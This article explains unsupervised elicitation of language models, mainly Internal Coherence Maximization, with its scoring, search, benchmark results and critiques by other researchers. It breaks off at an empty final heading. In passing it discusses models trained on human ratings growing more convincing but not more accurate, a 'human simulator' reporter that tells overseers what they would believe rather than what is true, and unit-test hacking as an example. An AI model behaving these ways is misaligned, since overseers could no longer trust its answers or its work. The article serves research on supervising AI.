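# Unsupervised elicitation of concepts that people lack or that a model never learned

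## What it would mean to elicit a concept that people lack or a model never learned

Unsupervised elicitation trains or prompts a language model to perform a task using answers the model generated itself, with none from people. Its developers intend it for tasks that people cannot judge reliably. They assume that the model has already learned the relevant distinction from text, so a method only has to bring it out. How far this can go is disputed. A model might draw some distinctions better than people do and others that people do not draw at all, but it is unclear whether the model's own answers can bring those out. It is also unclear whether the same methods can elicit a concept that the model never learned.

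### Pretrained models, labels and gold labels

A pretrained model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Predicting the next line of a proof or a product review takes a good deal of information about mathematics and about what customers like. But the model only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers rely heavily on labels, which are the answers that go with a set of examples. In one common task, each example is a school mathematics problem with a proposed solution, and the label is True or False depending on whether the solution is correct. In another, each example is a user's request with two replies, and the label indicates which reply is more helpful and harmless.

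Gold labels are the answers that a benchmark treats as correct. Researchers score a method against them and also train a copy of the model on them to get a ceiling for comparison. Gold labels can be less reliable than their name suggests. For example, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used the majority vote of four people as the gold label for each pair of replies. For mathematics, they had another language model check the steps of each solution against a worked answer.

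### Where human labels stop working

Training on labels pushes a model to agree with them, even where they are wrong. If annotators accept a proof with a subtle gap, a model that rejects the proof gets a higher training loss (the penalty for disagreeing with the labels) than one that accepts it. Training therefore penalizes the model where its judgment is better than the annotators'. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on faulty human demonstrations can end up worse than the pretrained models they started from, and that models trained on human ratings can become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

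Hiring more annotators solves only part of this problem. If each annotator is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right about 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. This improvement depends on the mistakes being independent. A shared error is one that most people make in the same direction, such as a popular misconception. Averaging more human labels does not remove it, and a larger panel is more likely to have a majority that gives the wrong answer.

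### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

Unsupervised elicitation doesn't need annotators, but it can only work if the model already has the skill. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) distinguish eliciting, which surfaces structure the model already contains, from teaching, which adds predictive structure the model lacked. Test scores alone do not separate the two, because a model with a dormant skill and a model with no skill can get the same score before training, and both can improve afterwards.

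Their proposal is to count how much the model had to absorb from the labels. Let the model predict each training label before it sees the label, and charge it −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. A label at probability 1/2 costs one bit and a label at 1/16 costs four. The model then updates on that label and moves to the next. Write ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on for these costs over n examples, and L for the average cost of a fresh example once training has finished. The excess description length is

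EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L.

It measures how much the model learned from the labels that carries over to new examples. With random labels it is about zero, since nothing carries over. The total stays small if the model already has the skill, because its loss falls after a few examples, and grows if the model has to learn the skill, because the loss stays high for many examples.

Two toy models in the same paper show why the totals should differ so much. A model given "What is 2 + 2?" could reply "4", "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2". It can already produce any of these, so one example is enough to determine which the task calls for. A single label can in principle eliminate many candidate rules, but only if the label was improbable beforehand. Averaged over the possible outcomes, a yes-or-no label removes at most one bit of uncertainty. Teaching is more like collecting a full set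 of coupons. If a task has 100 separate parts and each random example covers one of them, it takes about 520 examples on average to cover them all. Donoway and colleagues offer these models as illustrations, not as a theory of how neural networks learn.

Experiments so far agree with this picture. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the same measure across several model families and tasks from arithmetic to instruction following, and reports that eliciting takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough to reach a large fraction of the model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts, could recover up to half of the performance gap.

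All of this work supplies correct labels, though very few. Without any labels, unsupervised elicitation must get the little information that selects the right skill from the task description, the unlabeled examples and the model's own guesses. A person still has to provide the task description, and Anthropic, the AI company where most of Wen's co-authors work, notes that the method does not eliminate this kind of human input.

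Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the same line in terms of probabilities. If training rewards good answers while keeping the model close to where it started, the best it can do is to reweight:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets how strongly training holds the model in place. An answer that starts out 1,000 times less likely than its rival overtakes it only if its reward is higher by more than about 6.9β, and an answer whose starting probability is practically zero stays there. Li and Liu use the term accessible support for the set of behaviors that a model can practically produce on a finite budget. Elicitation reweights behaviors inside that set, and what they call capability creation enlarges it. Theirs is a position paper, and they concede that the boundary shifts with the computing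 budget and the way one samples from the model.

This picture needs some adjustment for labeling tasks, because "True" and "False" are always available as answers to a single example. Having a concept therefore has to be judged by the whole pattern of labels, and a task with 1,000 examples has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. Here, having a concept means favoring the pattern that follows it over the others, at least once something has indicated which concept is wanted.

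### Who has the concept, and whether the task points to it

People often have a concept but apply it badly. Wen and colleagues used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which post the man had written. Everyone understands the question, but five human annotators got only 60% right on the test examples. A pretrained model using labels from the Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) algorithm, which Wen and colleagues developed, got about 80% right, roughly the same as when it used gold labels.

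When the model has a concept that people lack, nobody can write a prompt that asks for it, label an example of it or check the result. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what a security camera will show and represents the world as a long list of positions in space and what occupies each one. People think instead about things like whether a diamond is in the vault or in a robber's bag, which is easy to compute from the positions. Expressing the model's concepts in human terms may be much harder, because the model could rely on a pattern among the positions that helps predict the next frame but that nobody has a word for. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a page about the same problem, describes a general gap between the understanding that gradient descent (the usual procedure for training neural networks) can build and what scientific inquiry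 that people can follow would reach with similar computing resources.

A model can also have a concept that nothing in the task points to. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The algorithm did no better than guessing. Llama 70B, the model in this test, can presumably recognize the word "sun", but neither the prompt nor the poems gave it any reason to sort by that word. The concept lacked what is usually called salience, which is how readily a model groups examples by a given feature from the prompt and the examples alone. Salience can also mislead. Canavan and colleagues tried several methods on politicians' statements, and most sorted them by political leaning although the prompt asked for factual correctness.

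Finally, the model may never have learned the concept. Suppose the training data contained no text in some small language, and the task is to mark sentences in that language as grammatical or ungrammatical. A dozen correct labels would not elicit the skill, because the model has no rule for them to pick out (unless a related language supplies one). Several thousand correct labels might produce the skill, but by teaching it rather than eliciting it.

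Success in one of these situations does not establish success in another. The blog experiment had a named concept, a prompt that used the name, and gold labels based on what the bloggers had reported about themselves. A concept that people lack has none of these. Failure in one situation does not establish failure in another either. The sun poems are no evidence that the model could not tell the two groups of poems apart, and a prompt that mentioned the sun might well have been enough to elicit the distinction. No rewording of the prompt would elicit a concept that the model never acquired.

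It can be hard to tell which situation applies, because an unsupervised method returns labels in all of them. The model's confidence is a poor guide. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments that have no factual answer, and every unsupervised method they tested was about as confident on the value judgments as on the mathematics. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) came close to the gold-label ceiling on some of Wen's datasets with methods much simpler than ICM. They still see no strong reason to expect such methods to elicit superhuman knowledge from very powerful models, because some human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong.

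### Two kinds of reporter

That last remark raises a difficulty even when the model has the concept and the prompt names it. A pretrained model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it can predict what people would say about a question, in addition to whatever it has worked out about the answer. Christiano and colleagues use "reporter" for the part of a model that answers questions about what the rest has worked out, and they distinguish two kinds.

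A human simulator is a reporter that answers with what a human judge would believe instead of what the model has computed. It answers correctly whenever people would, so testing it on questions that people can answer correctly does not show that it is a human simulator.

A direct translator is a reporter that answers questions by translating what the model represents as true into terms people use. Its answers differ from a human simulator's only on questions the human judge would get wrong, which are the questions people wanted the model's help with.

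Human labels cannot distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator if the labels are all correct, and if some are wrong, they favor the human simulator, which reproduces the mistakes. Removing the human labels removes this bias but does not by itself favor the direct translator, since a consistent set of human beliefs can also produce labels that fit together well.

There are three views on unsupervised elicitation, and a researcher can hold more than one. Wen and colleagues argue that a model's own labels can surpass human ones on tasks where the model is the better judge. They also argue, citing the sun poems, that elicitation can draw out only what the model already associates with the task. The third view, which builds on the work of Christiano and colleagues, is that labels can be consistent with one another because they match what people would believe instead of what is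 true.

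## How Internal Coherence Maximization labels data without human answers

Internal Coherence Maximization takes a pretrained model and a list of unlabeled examples and searches for the set of labels that fits together best according to the model. Researchers then use these labels like human labels, by putting many labeled examples in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on them. Wen and colleagues released the algorithm in June 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026, adding a version for larger datasets. The algorithm has two parts: a score for how well a set of labels fits together and a procedure for finding a set that scores well.

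### The score

Most of the score comes from mutual predictability. Take three claims, A, B and C, labeled True, False and True. To test the label on A, the algorithm writes a prompt that lists B and C with their labels, followed by A with its label left blank, and records the probability the model gives to "True". It does the same for B and C, then adds up the logarithms of the three probabilities. For a set D of labeled examples, with inputs x and labels y, the sum is

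P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples in D).

A label that the model predicts with certainty adds zero, and any other label adds a negative number, so better sets have sums closer to zero. The formula does not use the correct answers. The model can easily infer each label from the rest if the labels follow a concept it has, but the other labels don't help if they were all chosen by coin flips.

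Unfortunately, giving every example the same label also makes the labels easy to infer. After a long list of claims marked True, a pretrained model tends to expect another True, whatever the next claim is. The score therefore has a second term, which counts contradictions. The researchers supply a rule, written as a function c that equals 1 when two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, the rule is that two solutions with different final answers cannot both be True. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be True. The inconsistency count and the full score are

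I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D),

where α sets the weight of predictability against consistency. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50.

### Four statements about harmlessness

To illustrate the score, Wen and colleagues use four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
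4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing the checks without solving the problem. Each statement is paired with its reverse. The rule for comparisons alone would allow both statements in a pair to be False, but this example requires their labels to differ, which leaves four of the sixteen possible labelings. The table shows three of those four, plus the labeling in which every statement is True. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and the logarithms are natural.

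| Labels on statements 1 to 4 | Invented probability of each label given the other three | α · P(D), with α = 50 | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.6 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.3 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

Among the consistent labelings, the sensible one scores highest. The mixed labeling scores poorly because it favors both honesty and hacking the tests, and no familiar concept fits that combination. The fully reversed labeling is as consistent as the sensible one, since it always marks the more harmful option. It scores lower only because the statements use the word "harmless" and the model has learned what that word means.

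The labeling that marks everything True scores higher than all the others, even though it contains two contradictory pairs. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the penalty is 4. Per statement, the all-True labeling gains 2.7 points in predictability and loses 1 point to the penalty, so adding more statements of the same kind would not change the result. With these probabilities, α would have to fall below about 18.5 for the sensible labeling to score higher. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. Maximizing the score alone still left many contradictions, so their search repairs contradictions directly as well as penalizing them.

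### Predicting a label from all the others or only from earlier ones

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, compare mutual predictability with a closely related quantity that they call coherence. To compute coherence, one puts the examples in some order and predicts each label only from those before it:

coherence = log P(y₁) + log P(y₂ | y₁) + log P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

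These terms add up to the log probability of the whole set of labels, which lets Qiu and colleagues prove a bound on accuracy. Mutual predictability can't be interpreted as that log probability, because each label is both a prediction target and evidence for all the others.

Their toy example shows how coherence and mutual predictability are related. A model predicts which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. It assigns a 30% probability to mayonnaise on both and 17.5% to each of four combinations of other sauces. Both measures rank mayonnaise first. If mayonnaise on both had a probability of only 2%, and the other combinations 24.5% each, coherence would rank it last. Mutual predictability would still rank it first, because mayonnaise on one food makes mayonnaise on the other certain, while mustard on the burger leaves the choice for the fries at 50–50. Mutual predictability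 gives a perfect score to labels that imply one another, however unlikely they are as a group.

With thousands of examples, the two measures should usually agree closely. Once the earlier labels have made the task clear, the later ones add little information, so it hardly matters whether the prompt includes them. Qiu and colleagues compare this to pseudo-likelihood, a statistical method that replaces the probability of a whole configuration with the probability of each part given the rest. Most of the remaining difference is in the first few labels, where coherence gives a lower score to a set that follows an unlikely concept. Predicting each label from all the others takes more computation, so Qiu and colleagues regard ICM as suited to tasks with only a few possible answers, such as True and False.

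### The search

The mathematics task has 2,560 training examples, far too many to score every possible labeling, so the search adds labels one at a time. It borrows from simulated annealing, an optimization method that sometimes accepts a worse solution, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck.

The algorithm first picks about eight examples and labels them at random, because with no labeled examples the model has too little context to understand the task and does little better than guessing. When Wen and colleagues instead started by labeling the whole dataset, either at random or with the model's zero-shot predictions (its answers without any labeled examples in the prompt), the search often got stuck in a bad labeling.

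At each step, the algorithm draws an example. It can redraw examples that already have labels, which lets it correct earlier mistakes. It favors unlabeled examples that the consistency rule connects to labeled ones, for instance by multiplying their sampling weight by 100. It then provisionally gives the drawn example the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labeled examples.

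Next, the algorithm repairs contradictions between labels. Suppose the set already contains "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7", both labeled True, and the model also labels the new example, "5 + 5 = 10", True. The two answers to 5 + 5 contradict each other, so the algorithm tries the consistent ways of labeling that pair and picks the one with the highest score. It changes "5 + 5 = 8" to False, which fits better with "3 + 4 = 7" being True. The algorithm makes this repair before deciding whether to keep the new label, so a correct label can overturn an earlier mistake even when it contradicts several labels already in the set.

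The published pseudocode also requires that a repair raise the score before it is accepted. In the harmlessness example, a search that had already marked everything True might therefore keep those labels, since the sensible labeling scores lower. Repairs probably work best early, before a long run of Trues makes the model likely to predict another. The preference for connected examples should help, because it tends to add a statement's reverse soon after the statement.

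Finally, the algorithm compares the score after the repair with the score before the step. If the difference Δ is positive, it keeps the change. Otherwise it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ / T), where T is the temperature. At step n,

T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 · log n)).

The temperature is 10 at the first step, about 1.8 at the hundredth and about 1.3 at the thousandth. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and a 2% chance at the thousandth.

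Adding a label usually lowers the score, because each new term in the sum is zero or negative. The score rises only if the new label makes the others easier to predict by more than its own term reduces the sum. For a label with probability 0.9, that term lowers the score by 5.3 points when α is 50 but only 2.1 when α is 20. This fits Wen and colleagues' observation that a large α usually gives better labels but can make the algorithm reject too many of them. When the search is slow, they lower α to 20 or 30, without checking accuracy on any labeled data.

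On 128 examples, the search took an average of 2.0 steps per label on Alpaca (the pairs of replies), 2.5 on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 3.9 on GSM8K (the school mathematics problems). But each step takes a lot of computation. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that computing mutual predictability once means running the model on every example labeled so far, so the total number of runs grows with the square of the dataset's size. They estimate that labeling n examples takes at least n²/2 runs, which is about 33,000 for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. Labeling 256 examples with Llama 70B on four high-end graphics processors took them hours.

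### Fine-tuning instead of long prompts

Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledged another limit of the search in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a 2025 summary on Anthropic's website. All the labeled examples have to fit in one prompt, and a single example from the data used to train a commercial assistant can run to thousands of tokens (the word pieces a model reads). In the June 2025 paper, Wen and colleagues got around this by using ICM to label only about 6,000 of nearly 400,000 pairs of replies. They then trained a reward model, which scores replies, on those labels and used it to label the rest.

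The 2026 revision replaces the long prompt with fine-tuning. The model first labels every example without demonstrations, and the algorithm removes the contradictions. It then splits the dataset at random into parts called folds. For each fold, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on all the other folds and uses that copy to relabel the fold it left out. It merges the new labels, trains the model on them, and repeats the process with a new random split. With 5,000 examples and ten folds, for example, relabeling takes ten fine-tuning runs per round, whereas predicting each label from all the others would take 5,000.

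Examples that the consistency rule connects always go in the same fold. Otherwise, a copy could train on "A is better than B", labeled True, and infer that the reverse is False without judging either reply.

The repair is also simpler and, unlike the one in the original search, does not depend on whether the score rises. In each group of connected examples, the algorithm keeps the label the model is most confident about and changes the others to agree with it. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 for "honesty is more harmless than lying" and 0.6 for the reverse, the first statement stays True and the second becomes False.

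The scalable version never computes the score U, and it has no temperature or acceptance test. It also starts from zero-shot predictions on every example, and the original search often got stuck from this kind of start. Relabeling a whole fold at once may make it easier to recover from a bad start than changing one label at a time. Wen and colleagues used this version to label 5,000 pairs of replies with the pretrained model behind Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet.

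### What people still supply

Neither version uses a human answer to any example, but people still supply:

- the inputs, including the candidate solutions or replies for the model to judge;
- a sentence describing the task, such as "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B";
- the consistency rule.

To train an assistant this way, Wen and colleagues would also have people write the principles it should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

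The consistency rule can contain more human knowledge than it appears to. According to the paper, the rule for TruthfulQA was that two different answers to a question cannot both be True. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the rule actually used required two answers to get the same label if their gold labels matched and opposite labels if they did not. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and the candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the same gold label, so the rule forces the model to label them all True or all False. If the model is sure that one of them is wrong, it gets the other three right without knowing anything about them. It may not need even that much, because the four answers contradict one another, which makes the all-True option look unlikely.

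The mathematics and comparison tasks do not have this leak, because the rule for these tasks uses only information visible in the inputs, such as whether two solutions reach the same final number.

### Which parts of the algorithm matter

When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, the search almost always gave every Alpaca example the same label. This seldom happened on TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell only moderately. Since removing the rule also removes the leak, the leak probably explains only a modest part of the TruthfulQA result. Across tasks, the best runs without the rule were often as good as the best runs with it, but results varied more from run to run. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's performance and that the rule mainly prevents the search from giving every example the same label. An earlier method, contrast-consistent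 search, used logical consistency without mutual predictability and did much worse on the same benchmarks.

Wen and colleagues also varied the starting labels, using Llama 8B on TruthfulQA. Random starting labels gave about the same average accuracy as gold labels, with slightly more variation. When every starting label was wrong, accuracy dropped moderately. They attribute this robustness to repeated relabeling, which can correct a few bad labels as the set grows. The leak may also have helped, because a rule built from gold labels gives the search information about which answers belong together.

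Shrivastava and colleagues built simpler methods from individual parts of ICM. They measured how much each method closed the performance gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many gold-labeled ones. Examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap, presumably because even badly labeled examples show the model what kind of task it is. On Alpaca, prompting with a single randomly labeled example came within one percentage point of prompting with gold labels. On GSM8K, random labels reached at most about 61% accuracy, compared with about 68% for gold labels.

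Much of the remaining improvement came from bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the labeled examples for the next. Combined with the consistency rule, it closed 83–100% of the gap. Bootstrapping also picks labels to which the model assigns high probability given other labels, so this result does not quite contradict the emphasis on mutual predictability. But it suggests that computing the full score and lowering a temperature are unnecessary on these datasets. Canavan and colleagues cite this work for the claim that bootstrapped labels are about as accurate as ICM's and take much less compute to produce.

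The comparison is rough because Shrivastava and colleagues had to take ICM's accuracy from the original paper. Those figures may be too low, since the original prompts ended in a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official code, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers described similar problems. Stopping each run at its peak would have required gold labels, and ICM is meant for situations where nobody has them.

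Equally accurate sets of labels can differ in how useful they are. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped gold labels until they were exactly as accurate as the ICM labels. Prompts with the ICM labels still gave substantially better test results on every benchmark they tried. They suspect that the ICM labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. Random flips mislabel easy examples as often as hard ones, and a prompt that marks "3 + 4 = 7" as False makes it harder to tell what the task is. ICM's mistakes are more likely to be on examples where the model is unsure or has a consistent misunderstanding, so they disrupt the pattern less.

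*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) repeated this test on other data, including opinion surveys from different countries. Each condition used the same examples in the prompt and differed only in where the labels came from. Labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent again did worse, while ICM labels scored about as well as gold labels (71.7% against 71.2% on a global opinion survey). These scores are averages, and results varied widely between countries. Compared with using no examples, prompting with ICM labels substantially improved predictions for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and made predictions for Brazil worse.

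## The case that a model's own labels can surpass human ones

Wen and colleagues argue that a model learns most of what it needs to know about concepts such as mathematical correctness or helpfulness during pretraining, so later training should only need to elicit them. On this view, human labels are one way to do that, but they limit the model where its judgment is better than people's.

In support, they cite earlier comparisons between pretrained models and the same models after further training. Given enough attempts at a problem, the pretrained version is about as likely as the further-trained one to solve it at least once, and sometimes more likely. The two versions' text differs mostly in style, such as the choice of linking words. This suggests that further training mainly changes how readily a model uses skills it already has.

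Qiu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a model's own predictions could improve on the labels it receives. A large model can fit almost any training labels exactly, including the wrong ones. Favoring coherent labels counteracts this. The coherence of a set of labels is the negative of its description length, the number of bits needed to record the labels using the pretrained model's predictions. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 15/16, recording that answer takes about 0.1 bits and recording the wrong one takes four, so random mistakes make a set of labels less coherent. Qiu and colleagues prove that self-improvement works when the pretrained model's predictions closely approximate the process that generates the true data. The theorem doesn't establish that this condition holds for any particular task, which remains to be tested.

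If the view is right, a model trained on its own labels should do about as well as one trained on correct labels, and better than one trained on labels from people who judge the task poorly. The advantage over human labels should also grow as models improve, since the annotators stay the same. This assumes that the task description identifies the right concept, which it did not for the sun poems.

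### Three benchmarks

Wen and colleagues first tested ICM on TruthfulQA, GSM8K and Alpaca. For each task, they used ICM to label between 2,048 and 2,560 training examples, fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on the labels and measured its accuracy on separate test examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on gold labels for TruthfulQA and GSM8K, and on the dataset's human labels for Alpaca, where one person labeled each pair of replies. They later added a comparison with labels from GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, using the majority of ten answers as the label for each example.

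| Task | Pretrained model | ICM labels | Gold or human labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama 70B | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) | 81.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 8B | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) | 75.1% |
| Alpaca | Llama 70B | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |

Without any examples, the pretrained models scored about 60% on TruthfulQA, 50% on Alpaca and 48% on GSM8K, even with a prompt that Anthropic optimized to make pretrained models behave like assistants. ICM thus improved accuracy by 18 to 31 points and came within 1.1 points of gold labels on the two tasks that had them. Accuracy varied between repeated runs by about as much as that gap.

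ICM beat human labels on only one of the three tasks, Alpaca. Its lead of 2.5 points is larger than the variation between runs but amounts to only about 23 of the 933 test pairs. Labels from GPT-4o, a strong model, were no better than the human ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train commercial assistants may limit how well those assistants judge helpfulness and harmlessness. If so, this is the kind of harm from human labels that the view predicts.

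Wen and colleagues thought the results looked "too good to be true", so they repeated the experiment on several datasets and on a copy of the data without labels. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code on a pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, deleting the labels might not have exposed the leak in the TruthfulQA rule, because the data also contain identifiers that encode the rule, as Shrivastava and colleagues note. The results on GSM8K and Alpaca are therefore better evidence.

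The models might also have seen the benchmarks during pretraining. Wen and colleagues could not inspect Llama's training data, but they note that the model's accuracy without examples was close to chance and that they had turned the original questions into a different kind of task. Neither point rules out that the model had seen some of the answers.

As expected on this view, the larger model gained more on TruthfulQA. ICM did moderately worse than gold labels with Llama 8B and about equally well with Llama 70B. Simpler methods also support the claim that the model already learned the skill in pretraining. Shrivastava and colleagues took a model's answers to prompts without examples, removed the contradictions and fine-tuned the model on the result. This almost matched gold labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, so ICM itself deserves less credit.

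A model's own labels may match gold labels only when the training set is small. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labeled training examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on all of them, accuracy with gold labels rose by about 10 points. Their unsupervised methods gained less, in most cases nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. They did not test ICM at this size. Perhaps the first few thousand gold labels mostly elicit a skill the model already has, while the rest also teach it something new. If so, a method that matches a few thousand gold labels could still fall short of what a larger set would achieve.

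### Which blogger is the man?

To show that a model can surpass people, a test needs questions that people answer badly but whose answers are known. The task of picking which of two blog posts was written by a man meets both conditions. Wen and colleagues took the posts from the Blog Authorship Corpus, an academic dataset in which bloggers reported their own gender. They wanted to measure how well pretrained models could already do this task, not to make them better at guessing people's gender.

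The researchers hired five annotators through the freelancing site Upwork, all native speakers with extensive experience in reading and writing. Each annotator labeled 48 training pairs for use as examples in prompts and 100 test pairs for estimating human accuracy. The annotators never contradicted themselves, but they were right on only 53.8% of the training pairs and 60% of the test pairs. The pretrained model scored 79.7% with ICM labels, 80.5% with gold labels and 77.0% with GPT-4o's labels.

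The human figures appear to be averages over individual annotators, because 53.8% matches 129 correct answers out of 240, the total for five annotators, but no whole number out of 48. A majority vote might have been more accurate, but even if the annotators made mistakes independently, it would reach only about 68%, still well below the model. Sampling error on 100 pairs is at most about ten points in either direction, which would not close the gap either.

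This is why Wen and colleagues call the task superhuman. The correct answers come from the bloggers themselves, so a model can score higher than the human judges. On GSM8K, by contrast, a careful person with enough time could check nearly every solution. "Superhuman" here means better than these five annotators, and someone trained to identify authors from their writing might also outperform them.

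The test also illustrates how poor labels can hold a model back. At 53.8% accuracy, about 22 of the 48 human-labeled examples in a prompt would be wrong, so the labels give the model almost no information about what separates the two groups of posts. Prompts with human labels did not bring out the model's full ability, and neither did prompting commercial chat models without examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues reran the task, prompts with randomly labeled examples did significantly worse than those with no examples.

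In their rerun, though, the pretrained model scored about 75% without any examples, compared with about 65% in the original experiment. With many gold-labeled examples, it scored about 78%. They don't know why the results differ but suspect the prompt format. At 75%, the model beats the annotators by 15 points without any elicitation method, which strengthens the claim that it is better than people at this task. But it is also only about 3 points below the gold-label ceiling, so ICM has much less to add.

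### Training an assistant without human labels

Developers of commercial assistants use better labels than those in a typical crowdsourced dataset. Wen and colleagues compared ICM with such labels using Anthropic's training data for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In the June 2025 version of the paper, they trained one reward model on ICM labels and another on the human labels. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two replies, the model trained on ICM labels scored 75.0%, and the one trained on human labels scored 72.2%.

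Wen and colleagues then used each reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. Both assistants started from the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained for 20,000 episodes. A third reward model, which Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then compared their replies. It preferred the assistant trained without human labels 60% of the time. The researchers presented this as a win over a similarly trained human-supervised baseline.

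Both assistants were far weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer, on much more data and with a stronger reward model. It won 92% of comparisons against the assistant trained on human labels. Wen and colleagues had also built their reward models on the older Claude 3 Haiku, by what they called an oversight. The experiment therefore compared two sources of labels under limited conditions, and did not show that an assistant trained without human labels could replace a commercial one.

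The January 2026 revision replaced this experiment with one on a much stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet. The new experiment used the fine-tuning version of ICM, with 5,000 pairs of replies, and compared the resulting reward model with one trained on production-quality human labels. Two assistants, one for each reward model, trained for 250,000 episodes on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks. The reward model for Claude 4 Opus, a larger model, then scored their replies to RewardBench prompts.

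This time, the two assistants were about equal on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding, and it learned about 2.5 times as fast on the chat prompts. The 2025 abstract stated that both the reward model and the assistant outperformed their human-supervised counterparts. The 2026 abstract was changed to reflect this result, stating that the assistant matched its counterpart on average.

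Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better on mathematics and coding, where an annotator can check whether an answer is right. That would fit the view, which predicts that the model's own labels do better only where people judge poorly. But the paper doesn't report how accurate the human labels were in each category, so this remains a guess.

### Do stronger models gain more?

The two assistant experiments differed in too many ways to show what a stronger model changes. The revised paper also reports a more controlled test, in which Wen and colleagues trained reward models from both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet on either 512 or 5,000 pairs of replies. With ICM labels, average accuracy on RewardBench was:

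| Pairs with ICM labels | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 63% | 74% |
| 5,000 | 69% | 79% |

ICM benefits from a stronger model and more unlabeled data. Because unlabeled data is cheap and human judgments can be too expensive to collect in large numbers, Wen and colleagues compared 5,000 pairs with ICM labels to 512 pairs with human labels. The ICM labels did better by 15.2% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

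Compared with training on 5,000 human labels, ICM did slightly better with Claude 3.5 Haiku but worse on average with Claude 4 Sonnet. The difference was clearest on two difficult parts of RewardBench, one on chat and one on mathematics. Most of the reward models did little better than guessing there, while Claude 4 Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

In both comparisons, ICM did worse relative to human labels on the stronger model. If stronger models gained more from their own labels than from human ones, the opposite should have happened. Wen and colleagues reply that an unsupervised method can only bring out what the model can already do, so good human labels will sometimes beat it, especially on tasks with clear answers such as mathematics. They still expect unsupervised methods to do better than human labels for future models with broad superhuman skill on the tasks people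 care about.

This reply is consistent with the view, because the view depends on how well the model judges compared with the annotators, and Claude 4 Sonnet may not have been the better judge on the difficult parts. But a stronger model may also learn more from the same human labels. If that benefit keeps growing, human labels could stay ahead for longer than Wen and colleagues expect. The experiment included only two models, so it can't show how the trend will continue. The blog test is closer to the situation they have in mind, but it covers one narrow skill and its human labels were nearly random. A stronger test would compare the model with the best available annotators on a task where it outperforms them.

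A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench does not fully determine how useful it is. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the ICM reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels, but it produced an equally good assistant.

### Extensions by other researchers

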